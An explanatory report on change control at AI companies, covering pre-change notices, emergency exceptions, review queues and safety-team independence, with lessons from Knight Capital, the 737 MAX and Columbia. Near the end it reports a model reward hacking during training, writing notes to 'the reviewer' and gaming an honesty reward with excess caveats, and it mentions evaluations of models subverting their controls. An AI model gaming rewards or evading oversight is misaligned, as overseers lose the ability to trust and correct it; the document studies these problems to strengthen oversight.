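- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, with pass marks fixed in advance
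- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original's. Once the retrained model passes the tests, the manufacturer updates the label, tells users and keeps a record, but doesn't need to ask the FDA again.

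In a second version of the story, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but it must make a new application because the plan included no method for testing predictions. A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. In another example, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to check its results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The company must then make a new application, even though the FDA had already accepted the aim of the change.

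Two further features are useful for an AI company. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, which helps to stop small changes adding up unnoticed. It also generally cannot alter the plan without new authorisation, because otherwise a team that failed a test could lower the pass mark.

An AI company could use such a plan for routine additions to training. The safety team might approve, for the next month, any coding task that runs in a named sandbox with no network connection, uses one of three checked scoring methods, and passes a fixed set of tests for cheating. Engineers could then add hundreds of tasks, sending only an automatic notice for each. A task that used any other scoring method would go to the safety team. A plan like this might have eased the backlog behind Anthropic's freeze on training tasks in April 2026. It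 would also have made the company more dependent on its automated tests, so the safety team would have needed to read a sample of the tasks that passed.

These plans suit a medical device better than a general-purpose model. A device has a stated use, so its maker knows what to measure. A general-purpose model can gain an ability that no test in the plan covers, and its developer may not notice. The safest plans therefore rely on a boundary that holds regardless of what the model learns, such as a sandbox the model cannot leave. A plan that allowed "minor increases" in a model's permissions would have no such boundary. Each plan should also have an end date and a limit on the number of changes, because the assessment behind it goes out of date.

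### Emergency changes

An approval duty needs an exception for changes that stop harm in progress. If an engineer sees a model attacking another company's server, she should cut the connection before she writes to anyone.

Medical research has a well-worded version of this exception. In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board must approve much of the research that involves human subjects. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020), at 45 CFR 46.108, requires procedures to ensure that researchers follow the approved plan until the board approves a change, "except when necessary to eliminate apparent immediate hazards to the subject". The FDA's parallel rule, *IRB functions and operations*, has almost the same exception.

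Nearly every word of the exception limits what a researcher can do. If several volunteers in a drug trial develop an irregular heartbeat, the doctor can stop the doses at once, because the hazard is immediate and stopping is necessary to remove it. She doesn't have to prove that the drug is responsible, since the hazard need only be apparent. But she can't use the exception to recruit healthier volunteers or try a different drug next week. She also can't use it because the trial is behind schedule, since that isn't a hazard to the subject.

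An AI company could define an emergency change as the smallest change needed to stop harm that is happening or about to happen to people or computer systems. An engineer could then stop a training run, revoke a password, block a tool or restore the last assessed version of a system prompt without asking first. She would have to ask before restarting the run in a repaired sandbox, because the harm would already have stopped. The change at Flixborough would not have qualified either, because the plant was already shut down and keeping it shut longer would have endangered nobody.

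The difficult cases arise when the quickest fix weakens a control. Suppose a faulty monitor is blocking every answer from a model that hospital staff use to check drug interactions. Switching off the monitor might prevent harm to patients, but it would leave the model unmonitored. The engineer should not decide this alone. An on-call member of the safety team can approve the change by phone within minutes and confirm it in writing within 24 hours, as the SEC's proposal would have allowed for urgent changes. If nobody from the safety team answers the phone at night, the company can't promise such quick approval and should plan to take the model offline instead.

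Emergency changes also need an expiry date, which the research rule does not set. Without one, a quick fix can become permanent, and later engineers may mistake it for part of the design. The expiry date should end the permission to run the altered system, but it should not automatically undo the change. If an engineer blocks a dangerous connection and the block lapses after three days, the danger returns. If the safety team has not approved the altered system by the deadline, staff should return it to the last version the team assessed as safe, or shut it down if that version contained the fault.

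The last safeguard is a later review by someone other than the person who declared the emergency. The research rule requires institutions to have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks to people, as well as serious or continuing breaches of the rules. An AI company's reviewer should ask whether the hazard was apparent at the time, whether the change went further than necessary, and whether it should stay. The reviewer should not blame an engineer who stopped a run in good faith over a false alarm, or the next engineer will hesitate to stop one. Repeated emergencies from one team deserve more attention, because the team may be using the exception to avoid the queue, or the safety team may be answering too slowly.

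### Six examples

The table below is illustrative, and its lead times are starting guesses that a company would need to adjust. Each lead time begins when the safety team receives a complete notice. Rewording a system prompt has a short lead time because staff can reverse it quickly, but an edit that removes a safety instruction counts as weakening a safeguard and belongs in the last row. Consultation is enough for a new grader (the model or program that scores a test) because it does no harm until someone relies on its scores.

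| Change | Strength | Lead time | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding training tasks that fit an approved plan | Notice | None; software logs each task as it enters the run | Staff may withdraw a task at once, but any replacement must fit the plan |
| Making a filter on a released model stricter | Notice | None; staff send the notice before they make the change | Staff may act first and send the notice within 24 hours |
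| Rewording a released model's system prompt | Notice, with time for the safety team to object | Two working days | Staff may restore the last assessed prompt at once |
| Replacing the grader in a safety test | Consultation | Five working days before anyone relies on the new scores | No exception; staff keep the old grader or delay the result |
| Giving a model a new network connection | Approval | Five working days | Staff may cut a connection at once but may not open one |
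| Switching off or weakening a safeguard or monitor | Approval | Three working days | The on-call member of the safety team must agree first; after 24 hours, staff restore the control or take the model offline |

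## Writing the notice and getting an answer in time

The lead times in the table above start when the safety team receives a complete notice. A company therefore has to decide what makes a notice complete, who must answer it, and what happens if nobody does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has fitted most of this exchange into a single security control, which FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* reproduces for companies that sell cloud services to the US government. Under this control, software has to:

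- record each proposed change
- notify the people who can approve it and ask for their approval
- highlight any proposal that has had no decision within a set time
- block the change until the approvals arrive
- record every change
- tell named staff when an approved change is complete.

Each organisation fills in its own names and time limit. FedRAMP includes the control only in its Class D baseline, which has the most controls. An AI company could follow the same steps but not block changes that need only a notice.

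### What the notice contains

A reviewer who has never seen the system should be able to tell from the notice what to worry about. In the invented example below, an engineer wants a training sandbox to fetch software packages from an internal server.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What will change, and where | All 12 machines that run the code-repair environment will be able to download from the internal package server. They have no network connection now. |
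| Why | Engineers copy the packages by hand, which takes about a day a week. |
| Screening question | Question 1: the change gives the model a new network connection. |
| Part of the safety assessment | "The model cannot communicate between attempts." This relies on the sandbox having no network. |
| Limits | Downloads only. The server has no connection to the internet. |
| How to undo it | Remove the firewall rule and go back to the copied packages. This takes ten minutes, and the engineer tested it last week. It will not remove anything the model has stored on the server. |
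| Start and end | Monday 12 October at 10:00, until the training run ends on 30 October. |
| People | The engineer who will make the change, and a colleague who will check it. |

Including the reason helps because the reviewer may know a safer way to achieve the same thing. Here, a program outside the sandbox could copy in new packages every night, so the model would need no connection.

The entry on the safety assessment is the hardest to fill in. An engineer who can't find the relevant statement should write "I don't know", and the safety team should accept the notice as complete and take over the search. Otherwise engineers will delay notices about the changes they understand least. The screening question is easier to answer, and it helps the safety team spot changes that have been put in the wrong category. FedRAMP's standard change notice form (2026) has a field for the same purpose,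 where cloud providers explain their classification of the change.

### Making sure someone reads it

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital made 45 minutes of unintended trades that cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, traces the loss to an incomplete software change and describes a warning that nobody acted on.

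Knight was adding code for a new trading programme to its order router, the software that splits up customers' orders and sends them to trading venues. The new code reused a flag, a setting attached to an order, which had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades, which disabled the check that stopped Power Peg when an order was full, and nobody retested Power Peg afterwards. From 27 July 2012 Knight installed the new code in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight servers.

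At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that referred to the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

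Staff tried to fix the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, but orders kept arriving with the reused flag, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. An undo plan has to cover everything that changed together. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it restored an old system prompt but left a new tool connected, because nobody would have tested that combination.

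The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses by including the emails in its monitoring. This is plausible, although the emails reported a fault rather than a change, and a reader would have had to work out quickly what "Power Peg disabled" meant. The emails went to a group in which nobody was responsible for reading them. An AI company that posts pre-change notices in a busy chat channel would have the same problem.

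Notices should go to a single queue, with one member of the safety team on duty each day to accept them. Accepting a notice means checking that it is complete, assigning it to a named person and giving the engineer a date for the reply. An automatic "message received" isn't enough, because it shows only that the software worked. If nobody accepts a notice within half a working day, the queue should alert a deputy, then the head of the team. Any other team whose assessment relies on the component being changed should get a copy of the notice.

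The reviewer also needs enough context to interpret the numbers. When the market opened, senior staff at Knight noticed a large volume of positions building up in one account, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them already. A notice about raising a limit should give the old value, the new value and the value the safety team last assessed.

### Deadlines and silence

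The meaning of the safety team's silence depends on how strong the notification duty is. If the engineer only has to give notice, she can go ahead once the lead time has passed. If the safety team has a period in which to object, silence counts as permission, as it does under the FDA's 30-day route for drug manufacturers. The engineer can't tell, though, whether a silent team is satisfied or overloaded.

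Under a duty of approval, operations staff have to treat no reply as a refusal. Otherwise, whenever the reviewer was ill, giving notice would be enough to go ahead. A duty to consult is harder to apply when nobody replies, because operations staff have no view to consider. A reasonable rule would send the unanswered question to the head of the safety team. If there is still no reply after one more working day, operations staff could decide for themselves and record that they had no advice.

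Reviewers will often reply with a question. It is fairer to pause the clock until the engineer answers, and then give the reviewer the time that was left, than to restart the clock or let it run. If it kept running, an engineer could wait out the deadline by answering slowly. Restarting it for every question would prevent that, but the safety team could then delay a change forever without refusing it.

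A company can also stop letting a team make changes without a reply if the team has misused that permission. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* (2026), a cloud provider with a formal corrective action plan may have to delay its significant changes for longer than usual or submit them for approval in advance. An AI company could apply the same rule to a team that repeatedly sent vague notices and went ahead when nobody objected.

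### Recording conditions and checking them

The safety team will sometimes agree to a change on conditions, and each condition has to be specific enough to test. Two engineers could disagree about whether they had met "Make sure the connection is secure", but they can test "The package server refuses uploads from the sandbox" by trying to upload a file. The reviewer should write the condition into the notice, with the name of the person who will check it, the test they will use and the date. A condition agreed in a phone call will be hard to find three weeks later, when another team wants to allow uploads.

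Someone other than the person who made the change should check the conditions. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the installation, and the SEC thought that "a simple double-check" could have found the missed server. Knight had time for this check because the installation began five days before the new code had to work. Advance approval alone would probably not have helped. Knight intended to delete Power Peg and install the new code on all eight servers, so a reviewer could not have found the mistake by reading the plan.

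The check therefore has to come after the engineer has prepared the change but before the model can use it. In the example, the colleague would try an upload from each of the 12 machines, attach the results to the notice, and only then let the training run start. FedRAMP's catalogue adds a check after the change that any affected controls still work as intended. For a connection that will stay open for weeks, software should repeat the upload test every day, because conditions may change. Once the change is live, the safety team should correct the sentence in its assessment that is no longer true.

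### A message, a ticket or a technical block

Companies can handle this exchange by message, by ticket or with a technical block. Messages are the quickest and suit a first question about a half-formed idea. But they have no status, so nobody can list the ones still waiting for an answer, and a reply of "looks fine" may refer to an earlier version of the plan.

A ticket is a record in a tracking system, with an owner, a deadline and a history. The safety team can sort its tickets by due date, and anyone can later see who agreed to what. However, an engineer can still make the change while the ticket is open. She may do so in good faith, thinking a colleague has already received the safety team's answer.

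A technical block stops the change until a named reviewer approves it. The code-hosting company GitHub offers one for deployments, which put new code into use. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a deployment to a protected system waits until one of its required reviewers approves it. If nobody does so within 30 days, the job fails, so a missing reply counts as a refusal. A company can also set a timer that holds a job for up to 30 days, which would suit changes that the safety team may object to within a set period but doesn't have to approve.

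GitHub's *Actions* (2023) explains that a required reviewer could previously start a deployment and then approve it themselves. GitHub added an option to prevent this, but a company has to switch it on. One approval is enough, so if the list of reviewers included both engineers and safety staff, one engineer could approve another's change. The list should include only members of the safety team. GitHub's *Review deployments* also covers bypassing the required approval, so a company has to decide who can do that and make sure the safety team hears of it at once.

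A block catches only the changes that pass through it, so an engineer can bypass it by editing a setting directly on a server or pasting a new password into a model's prompt. A block also costs more to build, and a fault in it could stop an urgent repair. For changes that need approval, a company should use a block wherever it can and record the reasons and conditions in the ticket. A ticket alone is enough for notice and consultation.

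### When a change grows after the review

An answer covers only the change that the reviewer saw. If the change grows afterwards, operations staff have to send a second notice. The Boeing 737 MAX is a grim example of what can happen when the right people don't get one. The account below comes from a statement of facts that the U.S. Department of Justice (2021) published and that Boeing accepted as part of an agreement to defer its prosecution for conspiring to defraud a regulator.

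Two groups at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had to assess the new aircraft. One decided whether its design met safety standards, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots needed. Different teams at Boeing supplied each group with information.

The aircraft had a new flight-control function called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down. In June 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS could activate only in a sharp, spiralling turn at about 60 to 80 per cent of the speed of sound, which an ordinary passenger flight would not make. Boeing later extended the range down to 20 per cent, so MCAS could also activate at low speeds, including around take-off and landing. Boeing told the FAA's design group about the extension but did not tell the training group.

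In August 2016 the training group provisionally decided that pilots who already flew the previous 737 needed no more than a few hours of training on a computer. The group did not know about the extension, so it based its decision on outdated information. Boeing's chief technical pilot, whose team was responsible for informing the group, wrote that the approval was provisional, "assuming no significant systems changes to the airplane". In November he noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that no one had told them.

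According to the statement, the two men then deliberately kept the extension from the training group. The group agreed to leave MCAS out of its July 2017 report, so airlines' manuals and training materials did not mention it. The group learned of the extension only after a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. Another crashed in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two accidents. The statement does not establish that more training would have prevented either crash.

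A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of all charges in March 2022, according to an update to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case* says his defence was that Boeing's engineers had not told him about critical changes to MCAS. Flying's *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case* reports that he was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges, and that one juror called the affair more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication". A judge dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025 at the government's request, and WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused to revive it.

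Whatever the pilot intended, the arrangement was fragile because the training group depended on another team, rather than the engineers who extended MCAS, to hear of the change and pass it on. That team also had a reason to hope that nothing had changed. Boeing wanted to keep training cheap for its customers, and the pilot had written in 2014 that he would get the blame if the company lost the cheaper option. The people who make a change should send the notice of it themselves, to everyone who received the first notice.

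The condition on the approval was also too vague, since people can argue about what counts as a "significant" change. If the training group had written "MCAS operates only above 60 per cent of the speed of sound", anyone who knew of the condition could have seen that extending MCAS to lower speeds broke it. An AI company can make such conditions known by attaching them to the settings they cover, so that an engineer who tries to allow uploads to the package server sees the earlier approval, its condition and the name of the person who gave it.

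The duty to notify again should apply whenever a statement in the notice or the reply is about to become untrue, for example because of a wider range, a later end date, more machines, or a new use for the same connection. The second notice should link to the first and state only the difference, but the reviewer should assess the whole updated change so that small additions do not add up unnoticed.

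### How many notices a team can answer

In a simple queue model, delays can build up quickly as the number of notices approaches the team's capacity. If a team can review μ notices a week and receives λ, the average time from notice to answer is 1/(μ − λ) weeks. For a team that can review 50 a week, the average is one-tenth of a week (half a working day) with 40 notices and half a week (two and a half working days) with 48. The last column below gives the share of notices still unanswered after *t* weeks, which is e^(−(μ − λ)t).

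| Notices a week (capacity 50) | Average time to answer | Still unanswered after two working days |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 working days | Almost none |
| 40 | 0.5 working days | 2% |
| 45 | 1 working day | 14% |
| 48 | 2.5 working days | 45% |
| 49 | 5 working days | 67% |
| 50 or more | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

The model assumes that notices arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. It treats the team as one reviewer who takes notices in order of arrival and turns none away. It also assumes that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones, and that the queue has reached a steady state.

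Engineers on real teams tend to send notices in bursts before a release, which makes the delays longer. Several reviewers working separately would also be somewhat slower than in the model, because each review would occupy one person for longer. On the other hand, if every review took the same time, the average at 48 notices a week would fall to about 1.3 working days. A queue this close to capacity can also take many months to settle, so a new team may answer promptly at first and wrongly conclude that it has enough staff.

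Even with these complications, a few unnecessary notices can delay the answer to a serious one. Going from 40 notices a week to 48 adds only a fifth to the workload but makes the average answer take five times as long. Answering urgent notices first shortens their wait but makes the others wait longer.

Engineers have good reason to over-report, because an extra notice takes a few minutes, while a missing one could get them into trouble. It is better to remove whole categories of harmless change from the duty than to tell engineers to be less cautious, since a missed notice about a dangerous change could do far more harm than a slow queue. An earlier version of FedRAMP's rules, *Significant Change Notifications*, said that cloud providers should not send formal notices of routine recurring changes. An AI company's safety team could still sample such changes from the software log.

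Clear notices also shorten reviews. A spelling correction takes seconds to review if the notice shows the old and new wording, so eight of them a week would hardly matter. But if all eight were described as a "minor configuration update", each could take as long as a real review, because someone would have to find out what the engineer meant.

The model also gives a rough guide to staffing. To answer 95 per cent of notices within two working days, a team needs spare capacity for about seven or eight reviews a week, however many notices it receives. A team that can do 50 reviews a week should therefore add a reviewer or narrow the list of reportable changes when notices pass about 42 a week. If it waits until notices exceed its capacity, it may have to freeze changes while it catches up, as Anthropic did with its training tasks in April 2026.

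## Giving the safety team independence and the power to stop a change

A safety team with plenty of reviewers can still let a dangerous change through if the manager it would have to refuse also sets its budget. Independence means the people who want a change cannot punish, defund or bypass the people who review it. It has six parts: a separate reporting line, a separate budget, access to information without having to ask for it, the right to stop a change, a route of appeal, and protection from retaliation. A company can easily provide some of these and forget the others.

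### What goes wrong when a part is missing

If a reviewer has no separate reporting line and blocks a launch, the manager of that launch may later write her appraisal. San Onofre's oversight board had this weakness because it reported to the plant's management. The reviewer's and the manager's reporting lines have to meet somewhere, preferably near the top, because someone responsible for the whole company has less to lose from one late product than the person who runs that product.

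A safety team that reports outside operations but gets its money from operations can lose staff after an unpopular decision. It also can't pay for its own tests, so it has to accept or reject the operations team's figures without results of its own to compare them to. In an AI company, the safety team's budget has to include computing power, because repeating an evaluation of a large model takes chips that the training team also wants.

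The safety team should be able to read the code, settings, training records and monitoring logs without asking. A team that must request each document reveals what it suspects, and it can't request documents it doesn't know exist. The aviation regulators who set pilot training for the 737 MAX had to rely on Boeing for information about MCAS, which Boeing didn't give them. Broad access creates a security risk, so the company should log what the safety team reads.

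If the safety team has no right to stop a change, a duty to get its approval is only a duty to consult it. The reviewer on duty should be able to stop a change alone, because it can go live while people are still arranging a meeting. The stop should hold until someone with the authority to lift it does so in writing.

Both operations staff and the safety team should be able to appeal. If operations staff can't, the safety team's mistakes stand and engineers look for ways around them. The safety team needs the same right so that an executive in a hurry can't overrule it without the board hearing about it. The change should wait while an appeal is pending, because otherwise the result will come too late to matter.

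Protection from retaliation has to cover both the reviewer who refuses a change and the engineer who reports that a colleague made one without the required notice. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside safety evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and such fear can discourage reports even when a dismissal is justified. A company can reduce this fear by writing down in advance what staff may tell the safety team and outside evaluators. Someone outside the management line should also have to agree before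 the company dismisses a person who has recently raised a safety concern.

### Columbia

The best-known argument for an independent safety organisation comes from the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit its left wing. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but mission managers did not pursue them. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and Columbia broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

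The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) thought that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and managers had come to see the damage as something to repair between flights. They were also trying to complete the core of the International Space Station by February 2004. Safety staff attended the mission's management meetings but said little. The board found that safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for resources and could not do their own detailed analyses. So even a safety officer willing to object would have had little evidence to challenge the managers' belief that the foam was harmless.

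The board recommended an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements. Only this authority could grant a waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting a requirement. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board didn't want one manager to control the requirements, the schedule and the budget, because that manager could give up some safety to meet a launch date without anyone else's agreement.

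NASA set up a technical authority under its chief engineer and later divided it among engineering, safety and medical staff who report outside each project's chain of command. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the chief safety officer both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned more of the tank's foam. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them, partly because he feared a delay would put later flights under pressure. The two men accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle.

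Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't show that Griffin was right, since most risky flights succeed. The schedule still influenced the decision despite the safety officials' independence. However, their objections were on record, and Griffin, as head of the agency, had to publicly defend overruling them. Columbia's engineers had no comparable way to make a top official decide.

### The case against a separate team

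A safety team that is independent of operations may also know less about the systems it reviews. The engineers who run a training system know which of its warnings matter, and a reviewer from another department may not. San Onofre's lead inspector was independent, but too new to the work to be much use. Outside investigators at AI companies have a similar problem. After the Hugging Face incident, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the three investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

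A separate team can also make operations staff less careful. As an invented example, suppose engineers catch 80 per cent of their own faults and an independent reviewer catches half of the rest. One fault in ten gets through, compared with one in five without the reviewer. If the engineers relax because somebody else is checking, and catch only 60 per cent, the reviewer still catches half of the rest, but one fault in five gets through. The company is then no safer than it was before it paid for a safety team.

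These objections are strongest against a safety team that works far from operations and takes over responsibility for its changes. The engineer making a change should still have to state that it is safe and explain why, and she should remain accountable if she is wrong. The safety team's approval then adds a second judgement without replacing hers. The company can check whether engineers are becoming less careful by tracking how many faults they find before sending a notice.

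Embedding a safety engineer in the training team helps with the knowledge problem. She sits with the team, attends its meetings and reads its code, but the safety team hires her, pays her and decides on her promotion. She hears of a change while it is still an idea, and she can explain the system to colleagues who have never used it. Bank regulators similarly place examiners inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic used this comparison to explain why it lets outside evaluators work in its offices, though it admitted that the parallel was imperfect.

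After a year of working closely with a training team, a safety engineer embedded in it may want the launch as much as anyone. A company could move her to another team every year or so, though it would lose some of the knowledge that made her useful. It could also have her help write the notice and let a colleague outside the training team decide on it. For changes that need approval, this second arrangement seems worth the extra hours.

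### Who decides at the AI companies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has few of the six parts of independence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership (the chief executive or someone they designate) appoints the group's chair and members. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. Leadership also provides the resources for safeguards and makes all final decisions. The group can ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones, but it can't stop a release. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster".

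The main check on leadership is OpenAI's board, which can reverse a decision or order a different course, powers the advisory group lacks. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. However, the framework gives the group no procedure for taking a disagreement to the committee or the board, and both would probably hear of a quick change only after engineers had made it. Any employee can raise a concern about a breach of the framework, or ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. OpenAI does not commit to publishing how often leadership rejects the group's advice.

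OpenAI's governance framework refers back to these rules for deployment decisions. In the European Union, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited also oversee the most serious risks.

Four other developers divided the powers differently in the frameworks they published in 2025:

- **Anthropic** gave the decision on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer therefore helped to decide, and did more than recommend. But the holder of the post was also the company's chief science officer, so he was not separate from the research he was checking.
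- **Google DeepMind** required one of its governance councils to find the safety case adequate before it generally released a model with certain dangerous capabilities. These councils decide. The framework did not say who sits on them.
- **Meta** left the judgement to senior-level decision-makers, who review the findings of internal and external researchers. It did not name them, and it described no safety body with a veto over them.
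- **xAI** said that it intended to appoint a "risk owner" for each main type of risk. It did not say whether a risk owner could stop a release.

All five documents were mainly about dangerous capabilities and releases. None gave an independent team the right to stop an ordinary engineering change, such as a new network connection for a training sandbox. The companies may have internal rules that do, but outsiders can't tell. Companies revise these documents often, so anyone relying on them should check the version in force.

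### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly pledged "employee-level" access. Later that month both companies, along with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA, signed a voluntary White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

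The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on who would control the reports. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek approval over the full text. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors published them. Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less so for a finding that is merely embarrassing.

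Anthropic went further than OpenAI in the arrangements that followed. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what was redacted.

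Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic will fund the work of Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter by a group of evaluators opposing such commercial ties. An evaluator that hopes to sell more services to a company has a reason to soften its report, even if nobody asks it to.

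OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table below draws on announcements from two of the assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, which covers all four.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
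|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors | Six people for four months, with access restricted to the agreed scope |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; no published results about internal-only models |
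| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the inner workings of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on its requests for more information. But Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and can publish which requests OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive its unredacted findings. Transluce, an outside body, therefore has a written route to the board that the *Preparedness Framework* does not set out for OpenAI's own advisory group.

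Conversations with staff are a weaker point. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That may happen, but an engineer worried about an unreported change is unlikely to raise it if her employer must first be told that she wants to talk.

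Under the published terms, evaluators can investigate and report but can't stop a change, so they can't replace an internal safety team. They could, however, check whether the team does its job. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four pilots examines whether the company follows its own safety practices. To find out, an evaluator would need to read the queue of pre-change notices, compare it with the record of edits, and ask the safety team in private which of its refusals management had overruled.

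## Reviewing changes to training runs

A notification duty is harder to apply to a training run than to most of what an AI company operates, because the model changes at every step even when nobody edits anything. A large run lasts for weeks, during which engineers add tasks, correct scoring rules and update code. Engineers can undo a system prompt change by restoring the old prompt, but if they withdraw a flawed training task, the model keeps what it learned from it, mixed in with what it learned from sound tasks over the same days. The surest remedy is to roll back to a checkpoint from before the task was added, which discards all the training since then, good and bad.

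Anthropic and OpenAI have both described how they review changes to their training runs, but outsiders have had few ways to check these claims.

### Three days of discarded training

In February 2026, Anthropic staff saw signs of reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended) during reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks that didn't. It also kept gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling on disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint that had not yet learned the behaviour, and changed the environments to prevent the model from learning it again.

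Another reason to make staff wait for review before they tighten controls on training is that an engineer who adds a reward for honesty would probably call that change a safety improvement.

The notes to the reviewer appeared on tasks that may have had nothing wrong with them. Someone who inspected only those tasks would have missed the cause, because the habit of writing the notes came from other tasks in the mix. To trace a problem like this, staff need a record of which tasks entered the run and when, which a complete set of notices provides.

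The amount of training time lost in a rollback depends mainly on how quickly someone notices the fault. If the fault has been in the run for *D* hours and the company saves a checkpoint every *c* hours, the average loss is *D* + *c*/2 hours, since the last clean checkpoint is on average half an interval older than the fault. If a fault takes three days to notice and the company saves one checkpoint a day, the average loss is 84 hours. Saving a checkpoint every six hours would cut this only to 75 hours, while noticing the fault in half the time would cut it to 48. These figures assume that staff know when the fault entered the run. If they don't, they have to test older and older checkpoints until they find one without the faulty behaviour, and they may go back further than necessary to be safe.

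### The month-long freeze

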